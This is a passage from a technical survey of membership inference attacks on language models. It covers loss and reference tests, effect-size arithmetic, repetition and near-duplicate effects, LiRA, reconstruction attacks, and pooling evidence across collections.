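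As an invented example, suppose that the losses of different texts have a spread of 0.5, and that training on a text once lowers its loss by 0.02 on average. Then d, the reduction divided by the spread, is 0.04, and the AUC is 0.511. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members correctly flags 1.1% of members. With the same spread, an AUC of 0.68 requires a d of about 0.66 and so a reduction of 0.33, more than 16 times as large. Even then, the test flags only about 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

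The formula can also convert an AUC into a d. The loss test's AUC of 0.513 on the whole Pile corresponds to a d of about 0.05, and the reference test's AUC of 0.558 to about 0.21. These conversions are rough because real scores aren't exactly normally distributed.

A tester can't enlarge the gap once training is over, so most improved tests are designed to reduce the spread by correcting for how hard each text is to predict. This correction can also remove some of the signal. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* tests a score that subtracts half of the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from each token's loss. On WikiMIA, this cut the variance of the difference between a non-member's score and a member's to 47% of its original value. With the gap unchanged, that would have raised the ratio of gap to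 spread by 46%. The ratio rose by only 19%, so the correction must also have removed almost a fifth of the gap. Some of that gap may have come from the dates of WikiMIA's texts rather than from membership.

The paper also explains why the gap might shrink as the training set grows. On average, the gap in loss between members and non-members is exactly the model's loss on new texts minus its loss on its training texts. Under several assumptions, the paper proves that this gap is at least

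σ²/(2LN) − ε

N is the number of training documents. σ² measures how strongly individual documents pull the weights away from the values that are best for the whole population of texts. L limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and ε is how far the training loss ends up above its lowest achievable value. Any finite set of documents differs from the population by chance, and a model can lower its training loss a little by fitting those differences. The differences average out in a larger set, so ten times as many documents make the first term ten times smaller.

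This is a lower bound, and the real gap may be much larger. A large model that sees its data once probably finishes well above the lowest achievable training loss. In that case, ε may exceed the first term, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. The proof also assumes that documents are independent, but text on web pages is often copied from other pages. The argument makes it plausible that more data weakens the signal, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

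### Data, repetition and recency

Each Pythia training step adjusts the weights once, based on an average over 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The first epoch over the deduplicated Pile takes about 99,000 steps, so a 250-token excerpt is about one part in 800 million of what the model processes in that epoch. Later steps can also undo whatever the excerpt changed.

Duan and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects the attacks by running them on checkpoints from throughout the first epoch. They used the same 1,000 non-members each time and drew 1,000 members from the 100 steps just before each checkpoint, so the members were always equally recent. AUC started near chance, rose sharply over the next few thousand steps, and then declined gradually. They suggest that the model at first predicts all text badly, then overfits the modest amount it has seen, and later generalises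 better. For one model, with 2.8 billion parameters, AUC stayed near chance throughout, and they couldn't explain why.

Another possible cause of the gradual decline is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Developers commonly reduce it as training proceeds, so a text that arrives late changes the weights less. In a finetuning experiment in *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that memorization depended heavily on the learning rate. The checkpoint experiment can't separate this effect from that of the growing amount of data.

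Duan and colleagues next tested the step-99,000 checkpoint on members it had seen at different points in training. AUC was slightly higher for recently seen texts and fell to a plateau for older ones, a little faster in smaller models. This agrees with earlier research showing that models gradually forget training examples. It also suggests that finetuning data, which a model sees last, is easier to detect than pretraining data.

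Repetition has a clearer effect. Duan and colleagues attacked 2.8-billion-parameter models from Datablations, a family that other researchers built to study what happens when text is scarce. Each of the attacked models was trained on 55 billion tokens in total, ranging from 55 billion different tokens used once to about 4 billion tokens repeated for 14 epochs. AUC rose roughly in proportion to the number of epochs. Because the total was fixed, more repetition also meant fewer different texts, so the experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

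The results were less consistent for SILO, a family of models trained for several epochs on public-domain and openly licensed text. On Hacker News discussions, AUC rose over the first few epochs and then levelled off or fell. On computer-generated maths exercises, it fell as the number of epochs increased. These sources made up only 5.9% and 3.5% of the training data, and Duan and colleagues suspect that a fairly small model mainly memorized the sources with a larger share. They add that the exercises consist mostly of digits and variables, so each one may contain little to memorize. The number of epochs alone therefore doesn't predict how easy a text is to detect.

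Duplicates in the training data are another form of repetition. Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on the original Pile and one on the deduplicated Pile. For the largest models, the reference test's AUC on Wikipedia articles was 0.639 without deduplication and 0.579 with it. The loss test's AUC on GitHub code was 0.740 without deduplication and 0.678 with it. Web pages were an exception, with a slightly lower AUC on the version trained with duplicates (0.567 against 0.582 for the reference test).

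These numbers may understate the effect of duplicates. The model trained on the original Pile had completed only about 0.9 of an epoch, so it had not yet trained on roughly a tenth of its supposed members. It had also processed nearly 50% more tokens than the other model, which should have weakened the signal if more data has that effect.

Larger models tend to be easier to attack, but perhaps only when they have relatively little training data for their size. On the original Pile, the reference test's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.512 for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 0.639 for the one with 12 billion. Duan and colleagues found no such increase between two OLMo models, one with 1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 7 billion trained on 2.5 trillion. From the smaller to the larger, the loss test's AUC went from 0.515 to 0.516 on a collection of web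 pages and from 0.484 to 0.481 on Wikipedia. The deduplicated 12-billion-parameter Pythia they attacked had trained on about 17 tokens per parameter, compared with about 360 for the larger OLMo. They suggest that the amount of data kept the larger OLMo from being easier to attack. But they compared only two OLMo models, and several of the results were well below 0.5, so the members and non-members may have differed in other ways.

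### Phrases that members and non-members share

Even a text that was kept out of the training data consists largely of phrases that weren't. In held-out texts from the Pile, Duan and colleagues found these average shares of seven-word sequences that also occur in the training data:

| Source | Average 7-gram overlap |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% |
| arXiv papers | 39.3% |
| Medical papers | 41.0% |
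| Legal documents | 62.3% |
| Computer-generated maths exercises | 72.8% |
| GitHub code | 76.9% |

The sequences a text shares with the training data can come from many different documents, so high overlap doesn't mean that the training data contains a copy of the text. But overlap can still make members harder to distinguish from non-members. If a phrase occurs in a thousand training documents, one more occurrence hardly changes how well the model predicts it, so only the rarer parts of a member can show that the model trained on it. Non-members are also easier to predict because they share phrases with the training data.

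This was the idea behind Duan and colleagues' strict filter, which keeps only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%. On GitHub code, the filter raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.908, which corresponds to a rise in d from 0.70 to 1.88. But the blind classifiers also scored high, which showed that the filter selects non-members that are a different kind of text. Even with the lighter filter, one of the remaining GitHub files contains Burmese news text rather than code.

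A comparison of the loss and reference tests gives some idea of how much of the increase comes from unusual texts. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Source | Loss, usual non-members | Loss, at most 20% overlap | Reference, usual non-members | Reference, at most 20% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
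| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.715 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.615 |

On medical papers, the filter raised the loss test's AUC by 0.27 but the reference test's by only 0.04. Duan and colleagues suggest that the remaining non-members are so unusual that the reference model also predicts them badly, so subtracting its loss cancels most of the difference in loss between members and non-members. If so, most of the loss test's gain comes from the difficulty of the texts, not from a membership signal that the overlap had hidden.

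Web pages are better evidence that overlap hides membership. Both tests' AUCs rose by about 0.06 on them, while the blind classifier's barely changed. Duan and colleagues note that web pages already have little overlap, so the filter doesn't pick out such strange texts. A cleaner experiment would apply the same overlap limit to members and non-members, by choosing members whose phrases rarely occur in other training documents.

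### Could the filter explain the higher scores on OLMo-Detect?

The loss test had an AUC of 0.505 when Wang and colleagues compared texts from before and after an OLMo checkpoint. In OLMo-Detect, it averaged 0.56 on the pretraining data and 0.65 across all training stages. The results may differ because Shi, Xiang and colleagues filtered their non-members, whose 13-token overlap then averaged only 5.3%, whereas a split by checkpoint leaves both groups unfiltered. This is an inference from the two designs, and the results for individual kinds of data only partly support it.

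The filter explains the results for computer code best, because code has the highest natural overlap and a strict filter keeps the least typical files. The better tests averaged 0.64 on Java files and 0.59 on Python files, even though each member occurred only once in the training data. For web pages, repetition is at least as good an explanation, and for the mathematics problems, format and wording may matter more than the filter.

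Results on scientific papers are evidence against this inference. The non-members overlapped by only 3.1% on average, but the better tests averaged 0.50. The result was the same for one set of post-training data, where the overlap was 2.2%. If low overlap among non-members were enough to produce a signal, the tests should have done better on these texts. But a filter creates a difference between members and non-members only if the members keep a higher overlap, and matching the two groups' vocabulary may have prevented this for some kinds of data. The two benchmarks also used different models and texts, so comparing their scores directly can't settle the question.

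### Texts that are almost members

The usual definition counts a text as a member only if the model trained on that exact text. Duan and colleagues tested texts that narrowly miss this definition by replacing 1, 10 or 25 tokens in members with random tokens from the vocabulary. They set thresholds that wrongly flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of ordinary non-members and counted how many altered texts were still flagged as members.

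The loss test flagged none of the altered training texts as members at any threshold, even when only one token had changed. At the 10% threshold, the reference test flagged fewer than 1% of the texts with one changed token. By these scores, a slightly altered training text looked less like a member than a text the model was never trained on.

The loss test's result for a single token is surprisingly extreme. In a text of 250 tokens, replacing one with a random token that has a probability of one in ten million adds about 0.06 to the loss, plus a little more if it makes the following tokens harder to predict. With the spread of 0.5 from the invented example, the share of texts flagged at the 10% threshold should fall to about 8%, not to zero. The real spread would have to be far smaller to explain the result, so some detail of the procedure may have contributed. A low rate is less surprising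 with 25 random tokens, which would add well over 1 to the loss.

Milder changes had similar but smaller effects. When Duan and colleagues used BERT to replace 5% of the tokens with plausible alternatives, the 10% threshold flagged between 2.3% and 8.2% of the altered members, depending on the test and the source. When they had GPT-4 paraphrase the members, the threshold flagged between 0.2% and 1.7%.

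The model may have retained something of the originals despite these low rates. A misplaced token or an awkward synonym makes a text harder to predict, and this can easily outweigh the small trace that training left. The tests measure how well the model predicts one particular wording, so they are a poor way to find out whether it learned the content.

### How near-duplicates add up

Altered copies in the training data also affect how well a model remembers the original. Shilov and colleagues measured this by finetuning CroissantLLM on 100 public-domain books. They had another model write 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, and inserted ten versions of one passage at random places in each book. One version was the original, and in each of the other nine they replaced a set number of tokens with alternatives from a model that fills in missing words.

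After one epoch, they tested whether the ratio of the finetuned model's loss to a reference model's loss could distinguish the original passages from 100 similar ones that the finetuned model had not seen. The last column below converts their AUCs to d.

| Versions in the book | AUC | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| The original once | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 | 0.66 |
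| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 | 1.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 | 1.81 |

Nine further exact copies raised d by about 1.49, and nine copies with four tokens changed in each raised it by 1.27, or 85% as much. Copies with about a third of their tokens replaced still had almost a quarter of the effect of exact copies. Shilov and colleagues call this "mosaic memory" because the model builds its memory of a passage from overlapping pieces of different texts.

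The finetuning AUCs don't carry over to pretraining, because the books contained only 8.7 million tokens and the model had seen the passages recently. In CroissantLLM's far larger pretraining data, ten repetitions of a planted passage gave the loss test an AUC of only 0.509. The finetuning experiment is better evidence of how near-duplicates compare with exact copies than of how easy either is to detect.

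*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) later reported the same phenomenon in major language models, with a near-duplicate contributing up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy. Imperial College London's announcement of these results, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), gives a range of 60% to 80% for copies with 10% of their content changed.

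According to the later work, this memory depends mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. In the 2024 experiments, copies strengthened the memory more when the replacement words fitted the context, which gave some reason to expect meaning to matter more. But a word that fits the context also disturbs the surrounding text less, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Near-duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the sequences that occur more than once in the Pile also had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four changed tokens. 10% of the sequences had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Developers often remove repeated passages only if at least 50 consecutive tokens match, so a few scattered changes are enough for a copy to survive. A text that occurs once in a deduplicated collection may therefore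 still have several near-duplicates there, and researchers who count only exact copies will underestimate how often the model saw its wording.

### Which definition of membership is useful?

The exact definition of membership is too narrow for many privacy questions, which depend on whether the training data contained certain information in any wording. Duan and colleagues give the example of a confidential note that reads "Product launch in Q2, 2025". Someone who learns that the training data contained "Q2 2025 release" has learned the same secret. Similarly, a patient's privacy is no better protected if the model trained on a reformatted copy of a medical record instead of the original.

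Differential privacy has the same limitation. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record would make little difference to the trained model. Duan and colleagues point out that it doesn't automatically protect information shared by similar records, since removing one leaves the others in place.

Copyright questions usually concern a particular work, so a definition of membership based on information alone would be too broad, since two newspapers can report the same facts independently. A definition based on near-duplicates is more suitable because a scanned novel with a few misread letters is still a copy of the novel. Counting shared phrases would also be too broad. The average held-out GitHub file shares more than three quarters of its seven-word sequences with the training data, but this overlap doesn't make it a copy of any training file.

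Even when the training data contains a near-duplicate of a text, the copy may have come from another source. A passage from a novel may have come from the book itself, a review that quotes it, or a fan's website. Training on any of these lowers the model's loss on the passage, but only the first means that the developer trained on the book.

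## Do attacks with reference models or deeper access do better?

Losses vary so much between texts that the small drop from training on one of them is usually hard to detect. A tester with enough computing power can avoid comparing different texts by training many models, some with a given text and some without, and measuring how its loss changes. On language models trained for one epoch, this approach clearly beats guessing but is still unreliable. Several recent attacks use the target model's weights instead, but their largest reported gains come from evaluation sets whose members and non-members also differ in other ways.

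### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, in the 2021 paper where they also recommended judging attacks at low false positive rates. LiRA compares the hypothesis that the target model's training data contained the text with the hypothesis that it didn't. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test computes how probable the observation is under each hypothesis and puts a threshold on the ratio. No other test with the same false positive rate catches more members.

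Nobody can calculate how probable a whole model is, so LiRA reduces the model to one number, its loss on the text. The attack then has four steps:

1. Collect data of the same kind as the target's training data, draw many random subsets, and train a reference model on each. Half of the subsets contain the text.
2. Compute every reference model's loss on the text. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on it (IN) and another from models that didn't (OUT).
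3. Fit a normal distribution to each group, which takes only a mean and a spread.
4. Compute the target model's loss on the text and compare its probability density under the two distributions:

Λ(x) = p(target's loss; IN) / p(target's loss; OUT)

Suppose the models that trained on the ferret sentence have an average loss of 0.85 on it, the others average 0.90, and both groups have a spread of 0.04. If the target's loss is 0.85, the ratio is 2.2, so this loss is about twice as likely from a model that trained on the sentence as from one that didn't. In the version where the mayor is called Anna, all the losses are about 0.23 lower, so the averages are 0.62 and 0.67. If the target's loss on that version is 0.67, the ratio is 0.46, which points to a non-member. A plain loss test would rank the Anna version as the more likely member, because 0.67 is lower than 0.85.

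LiRA corrects for difficulty because it compares a model's loss on a text only with other models' losses on the same text. A single reference model also gives an estimate of difficulty, but it can't show how much the loss varies between models of the same kind or how much training on the text changes it. When Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on random halves of a data set, the IN and OUT distributions were much further apart for some images than for others.

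The ratio of gap to spread shows how much this can help. In the invented example where training lowered a text's loss by 0.02 and losses varied between texts with a spread of 0.5, the ratio was 0.04 and the AUC was 0.511. LiRA replaces that spread with the spread of one text's loss across models. If the new spread is 0.04, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the AUC to 0.64. The remaining variation comes from the other texts in each training set and from random choices such as their order, so a better estimate of difficulty can't remove it.

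Fitting normal distributions matters most at low false positive rates. With 128 OUT models, a tester can't directly measure a false positive rate of one in a thousand, but can estimate it from a fitted curve if the curve has the right shape. In image classifiers, neither the loss nor the probability p of the correct category is normally distributed. Carlini and colleagues therefore used log(p/(1 − p)), which is approximately normal.

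On a classifier for small photographs, LiRA with 256 reference models caught 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the plain loss attack caught none. Correcting for each image's difficulty raised the share of members caught to 1.7%. Rescaling the probabilities and fitting normal distributions raised it to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted versions of each image brought it to 8.4%.

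LiRA's advantage over simpler methods was much smaller on text. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 for 20 epochs on half of a collection of a million sentences. At the same false positive rate, LiRA caught 1.4% of members, while an attack that only subtracts the average loss of the OUT models caught 1.1%.

LiRA's results also depend on how closely the target fits its training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA's effectiveness by attacking models that were overconfident on their training examples. The paper found that LiRA's success was strongly related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. A language model that has seen each text once has nearly the same loss on both, so by this measure it should be a difficult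 target.

### Why an outsider can't run it on a frontier model

Researchers still use LiRA as the main benchmark for newer attacks of this kind, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). But running it with 128 reference models, each as large as the target and trained on as much text, takes 128 times as much compute as training the target. An auditor can use the same models to test many texts, as long as each text appears in half of the training sets. Someone who wants to test a single novel still has to train all 128 models, and has to train new ones to test a second novel that comes up later.

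Carlini and colleagues' offline version avoids retraining for each new text by using only OUT models, which the tester can train in advance. It calculates how unusual the target's low loss would be among the losses of those models. In their experiments, its true positive rate at 0.1% false positives was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of models. The tester still has to train dozens of models comparable to the target.

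Other obstacles are less severe in principle. In an experiment with images, LiRA worked about as well when the reference models and the target shared no training data. In another experiment, a slightly wrong guess about the target's architecture lowered the true positive rate from 5% to 4%. But the rate also fell when the reference models' images came from a different source than the target's, and outsiders don't know the mix of sources in a frontier model's training data. They would also need the target's loss on the text, which commercial services often don't provide.

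### More than 4,000 small language models

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA on much larger training sets than earlier studies had used. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a collection of web pages. For each experiment, they took a pool of texts twice the size of the training set and trained each model on its own random half. Each text is therefore a member for about half of the models and a non-member for the others, which rules out differences in date, source or style between members and non-members.

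They first varied the number of reference models for a target with 140 million parameters. The AUC rose by 13% between 2 and 16 reference models, by another 8% between 16 and 128, and by only 0.2% between 256 and 512. They used 128 in most later experiments, half of them IN and half OUT.

A tester whose budget allows only a few reference models may do better with RMIA, a competing attack that also compares the text with other texts from the same population. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA had 0.594. With 64 reference models, LiRA was ahead, 0.678 to 0.658.

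The main experiment imitated ordinary pretraining. Each model trained for one epoch on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
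| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These AUCs are all above chance but below 0.7, and they show no steady trend with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may contribute, or that another rule for choosing the amount of data might give a smoother pattern. Random differences between runs seem too small to explain the whole drop from 0.689 to 0.547, because the AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.007 when the team retrained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on a smaller data set.

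Training details may matter more. In another experiment, a 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after its first epoch, compared with 0.678 in the table. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between runs and to substantially different learning rates. Changing only the learning rate's decay schedule had little effect, with AUCs between 0.660 and 0.676.

The true positive rate rose steadily with the number of parameters once they trained all the models on the same 8.3 million texts. Each text had roughly 400 tokens, so the smallest model processed about 330 tokens per parameter and the largest about three. This fits Duan and colleagues' suggestion that a larger model is easier to attack only if its training data doesn't grow with it.

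Training a model on less data doesn't always help the attacker. For models with 140 million parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 with both 50,000 and 10 million. At 128 texts per step, training on 50,000 texts takes only about 390 steps, which was probably too few for the model to learn much about any text. Duan and colleagues found a similar rise and fall across checkpoints.

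### Repetition, timing and length

Hayes and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of a smaller training set, which the earlier Datablations results did not allow. They trained one 44-million-parameter model for one pass over its full data set and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the first model. On the second, it was 0.628 after one pass and 0.744 after two, so almost all of the increase came from repeating the texts.

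At very low false positive rates, the attack was less successful after the second pass than after the first, even though its AUC was higher. The higher AUC would not have helped an auditor who needs to avoid false accusations.

LiRA can become almost perfect when the model trains on the same texts more times. The AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through 7 million texts. With about 500,000 texts, it reached 0.864 after two passes, 0.944 after three, and close to 1 after 13. These conditions are far from ordinary pretraining, but the results show that the attack works when the model retains enough of its training data.

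Removing duplicates from C4 barely changed the AUC, which fell from 0.683 to 0.680. But the filter removed only about 4% of the texts, so most of the repeated wording may have remained.

Hayes and colleagues also examined which members LiRA detects. For texts from most of the training run, the average probability of a correct verdict was close to one half. It rose for texts from the last part of training, which supports the idea that models gradually forget what they saw earlier. The most easily detected texts also tended to be longer and contain more unusual words. Length may help because random changes in individual token probabilities partly cancel when averaged over a long text.

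Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between two measures of memorization: how easily LiRA detected a text and how likely the model was to reproduce it. They tested the 1,000 texts that were easiest to detect, giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculating how likely it was to produce the next 50.

A passage can be detectable as training data even if the model would almost never generate it. If a model has a loss of 3 per token on a 50-token passage, it generates the passage with probability e⁻¹⁵⁰. Training that lowers the loss to 2.9 raises that probability about 150-fold, to e⁻¹⁴⁵. LiRA might detect the change, but the passage is still far too unlikely ever to appear. Conversely, a model may easily complete a well-known phrase even if one particular document hardly helped it learn the phrase.

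### Verdicts that change when the model is retrained

An AUC is an average over many texts, so it can stay the same while the classifications of individual texts change. Hayes and colleagues measured these changes across the 127 versions of the 302-million-parameter model, which were all trained on the same 500,000 or so texts in different random orders. They ran LiRA on every version with the same 128 reference models and set a separate threshold for each version to get the chosen false positive rate.

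The average AUC was stable at 0.752. But at a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts for about 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that 52 to 75 of the 127 verdicts on each were "member". Under a looser definition of instability, which covers texts flagged in roughly 28% to 72% of the versions, the share was about 40%.

Even many of the correct verdicts were unstable. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the members that LiRA correctly identified had coin-flip verdicts, and 42% did under the looser definition. Hayes and colleagues conclude that such a correct verdict may reflect randomness in one training run and isn't reliable knowledge about the text.

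These figures measure only how often LiRA flags a member. The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on how often LiRA would flag the same text in models that hadn't trained on it. If it flags a text in half of the runs that include it and in 2% of those that don't, a flag still multiplies the odds of membership by 25. At the 2% setting, only about 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip verdicts. The instability therefore weakens "non-member" verdicts much more than flags, because LiRA could easily have flagged the same text in another run.

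The experiment also used far fewer texts than the 15 million that the model would have had under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule. It doesn't directly show how common unstable verdicts are under ordinary conditions, where the overall signal is weaker.

### What these results say about larger models

Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. This is a reasonable practical benchmark, since few testers will have 128 reference models trained exactly like their target, but it isn't a mathematical limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, LiRA is the best test only for the statistic it uses, here the model's loss, and only if the fitted distributions are accurate. When Hayes and colleagues used the model's raw output scores instead, the AUC on the 140-million-parameter model fell from 0.678 to 0.576. The choice of statistic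 therefore matters, and another one might do better than the loss.

The AUCs in the main experiment also show no trend that could be extrapolated to frontier models. Larger models were easier to attack when the amount of data stayed fixed, but developers usually increase the data too, often well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Repeated sources and texts seen late in training could make membership easier to detect again. The experiments also used random web pages, so even with a low average AUC, attacks could do much better on a particular kind of text, such as the mathematics problems in OLMo-Detect.

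### Training the target model further

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further as well as calculate probabilities. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* to see which texts the target model learns to reconstruct. They expect members to be easier to reconstruct, even if the unmodified model doesn't reproduce them.

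In the ADRA attack, the tester gives the model the beginning of a candidate text and has it generate several continuations. The tester scores each one by how much wording it shares with the real ending and uses the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. After several rounds, the tester has the model generate new continuations and uses their similarity to the real ending as the membership score.

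Rewarding only the real ending could teach the model the text, whether or not it was a member. ADRA therefore compares each continuation with the real ending and several endings from other candidate texts, and bases the reward on the best match. A variant, ADRA+, starts with a membership estimate from a test such as Min-K%. The higher this estimate, the more weight the real ending gets in the reward.

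Yin and colleagues report that their attacks improve on the previous runner-up by 10.7% on average. The table compares ADRA+ with the best of the other tests they ran, including scores based on loss and on generated continuations.

| Evaluation set | Difference between members and non-members | AUC of ADRA+ | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Books' publication dates | 0.784 | 0.736 |
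| WikiMIA-2024 Hard | Dates of article versions | 0.606 | 0.543 |
| arXiv papers from OLMo 3's data | Papers' dates | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| AIME competition problems | 2021–2024 against 2025 | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Olympiad problems | Random split | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| Aya (post-training data) | Included in the training mix or left out | 0.665 | 0.680 |
| WildChat (post-training data) | Included in the training mix or left out | 0.656 | 0.662 |

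All the clear gains come from datasets that separate members from non-members by date. On BookMIA, Das and colleagues' blind classifier did better than ADRA+ without using any model. On the arXiv papers, the zlib and Min-K%++ scores had AUCs of 0.423 and 0.374. Values that far below chance suggest members and non-members differ in how difficult they are to predict. WikiMIA-2024 Hard controls for this better by pairing versions of the same article, and ADRA+ had an AUC of only 0.606 on it.

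ADRA+ could amplify a difference in dates between members and non-members. If Min-K% gives older texts a higher membership estimate, the reward will favour their real endings, and the model will learn to reconstruct them better. Running the attack on a similar model that wasn't trained on the members would show how much of the score comes from this effect.

The olympiad problems are the cleanest test because Yin and colleagues split them at random and then finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one part. ADRA+ beat Min-K%++ by 0.10 but only tied with the reference-model score. The reference was unusually good because it was the base model from which the target had been developed. Many open models have a published base model, so a tester could often use the simpler reference-model score with much less computation.

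ADRA outperformed the reference score when Yin and colleagues tested paraphrases of the same problems. Its AUC was 0.694, while the reference score's fell to 0.601. This suggests that further training can bring out knowledge of a text's content that a test of exact wording misses. But the model had learned these problems in recent finetuning, so the result doesn't show that ADRA works on a text the model saw in one pass of pretraining.

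Yin and colleagues' highest AUC, 0.984, comes from distillation, in which one model trains on another's output. They finetuned a model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then had the attack distinguish that reasoning from text Gemini 2.0 Flash had written for the same questions. The finetuned model could have learned DeepSeek's style from the other training examples, so a high score is better evidence of which model wrote the training data than of whether any single text was in it. A blind classifier might also distinguish the two models' writing.

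### Attention, gradients and changes to the weights

The evidence for AttenMIA, which uses attention patterns, has the same weakness. Testing it on a random split without strict filtering would show whether attention patterns contain any signal of membership beyond the words of the text.

*G-Drift MIA* (2026) proposes to infer membership from "gradient-induced feature drift", a shift in the model's internal features. A gradient gives the direction in which a training step would change the weights. A text that the model has already learned may produce a smaller gradient, but the gradient's size also depends on the text's difficulty. A surprising name such as Ysolde produces a large gradient whether or not the model trained on the sentence, so an attack based on gradients needs to correct for difficulty, just as one based on loss does.

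Carlini and colleagues noted in 2021 that access to gradients had raised the AUC of attacks in earlier work, but they left open whether it also helps at low false positive rates. MoPe, which adds noise to a language model's weights, and finetuning on known non-members have both had discouraging results on carefully matched texts. There are many other ways to use a model's weights, but these two have so far given no sign that deeper access recovers a signal from ordinary pretraining that the loss misses.

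## When does detection succeed?

A score that is nearly useless for judging one text can still show clearly whether a model trained on thousands of texts from the same source, because random differences in how hard the texts are to predict average out but the effect of training doesn't. Single texts also become detectable if a model trains repeatedly on a small data set, as in finetuning, and to a lesser extent if the training data contains many copies of them.

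### How weak scores add up

Suppose a tester has n texts that may be members and n texts from the same source that are certainly non-members. The average scores of the two groups differ by d, measured in units of the spread. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives an expected z of

z = d × √(n/2)

In the earlier invented example, d was 0.04 and the AUC for single texts was 0.511. With 1,000 texts per group, the expected z is only 0.9, and chance alone produces a value at least that high almost one time in five. A z of 3.09 or more occurs by chance once in 1,000 tests. To reach that value on average, the tester needs

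n = 2 × (3.09 / 0.04)² ≈ 12,000 texts per group

Even then, the actual z will fall short of 3.09 half the time. For a 90% chance of reaching it, the tester needs about 24,000 texts per group.

The required number of texts is inversely proportional to the square of d. At a d of 0.2, roughly the reference test's result on the whole Pile, about 480 texts per group are enough. But if the developer used only half of the suspect texts, the average gap is half as large and the tester needs four times as many texts.

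This arithmetic assumes that the scores are independent, but paragraphs from the same novel share an author, a style and a cast of characters, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two paragraphs' scores is 0.1, averaging over the whole book raises d to at most √10, or about 3.2, times its value for one paragraph, however long the book is. A d of 0.04 for one paragraph then rises to at most 0.13 for the book, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.54 for telling member books from non-member books. Ten thousand separate articles are therefore much better evidence than ten thousand paragraphs from one book.

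### From sentences to collections

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) measured how detection improves with the amount of text. They used Pythia models, with members from the Pile's training data and non-members from its held-out parts. For each paragraph of up to 2,048 tokens, they computed ten simple scores, including perplexity, zlib and several versions of Min-K%. They combined these into one score with a linear classifier trained on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. To judge a document or a collection of documents, they compared the scores of all its paragraphs with those of known non-members.

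These are the AUCs for the model with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Unit tested | arXiv papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

Single documents were detectable to a useful degree only on arXiv, where they average about 14,000 tokens. The average Wikipedia article in the Pile has about 730 tokens, so it has little text from which to combine evidence of membership.

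The collection results roughly fit the square-root rule. If each of the 500 documents contributed one independent paragraph score, d would grow by a factor of √500, or about 22, and the paragraph AUCs in the table would become 0.94, 0.73 and 0.90. The agreement may be partly luck, because another table in the paper gives an AUC of 0.557 for arXiv paragraphs, at which the rule would imply almost perfect detection.

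Pooling can't help where there is no signal. For collections of 500 documents, the AUC was 0.497 on GitHub code and 0.550 on ordinary web pages, and of the ten sources in one comparison by Puerto and colleagues, only arXiv and Wikipedia exceeded 0.71. They estimate that pooling works only if the paragraph AUC is above 0.51.

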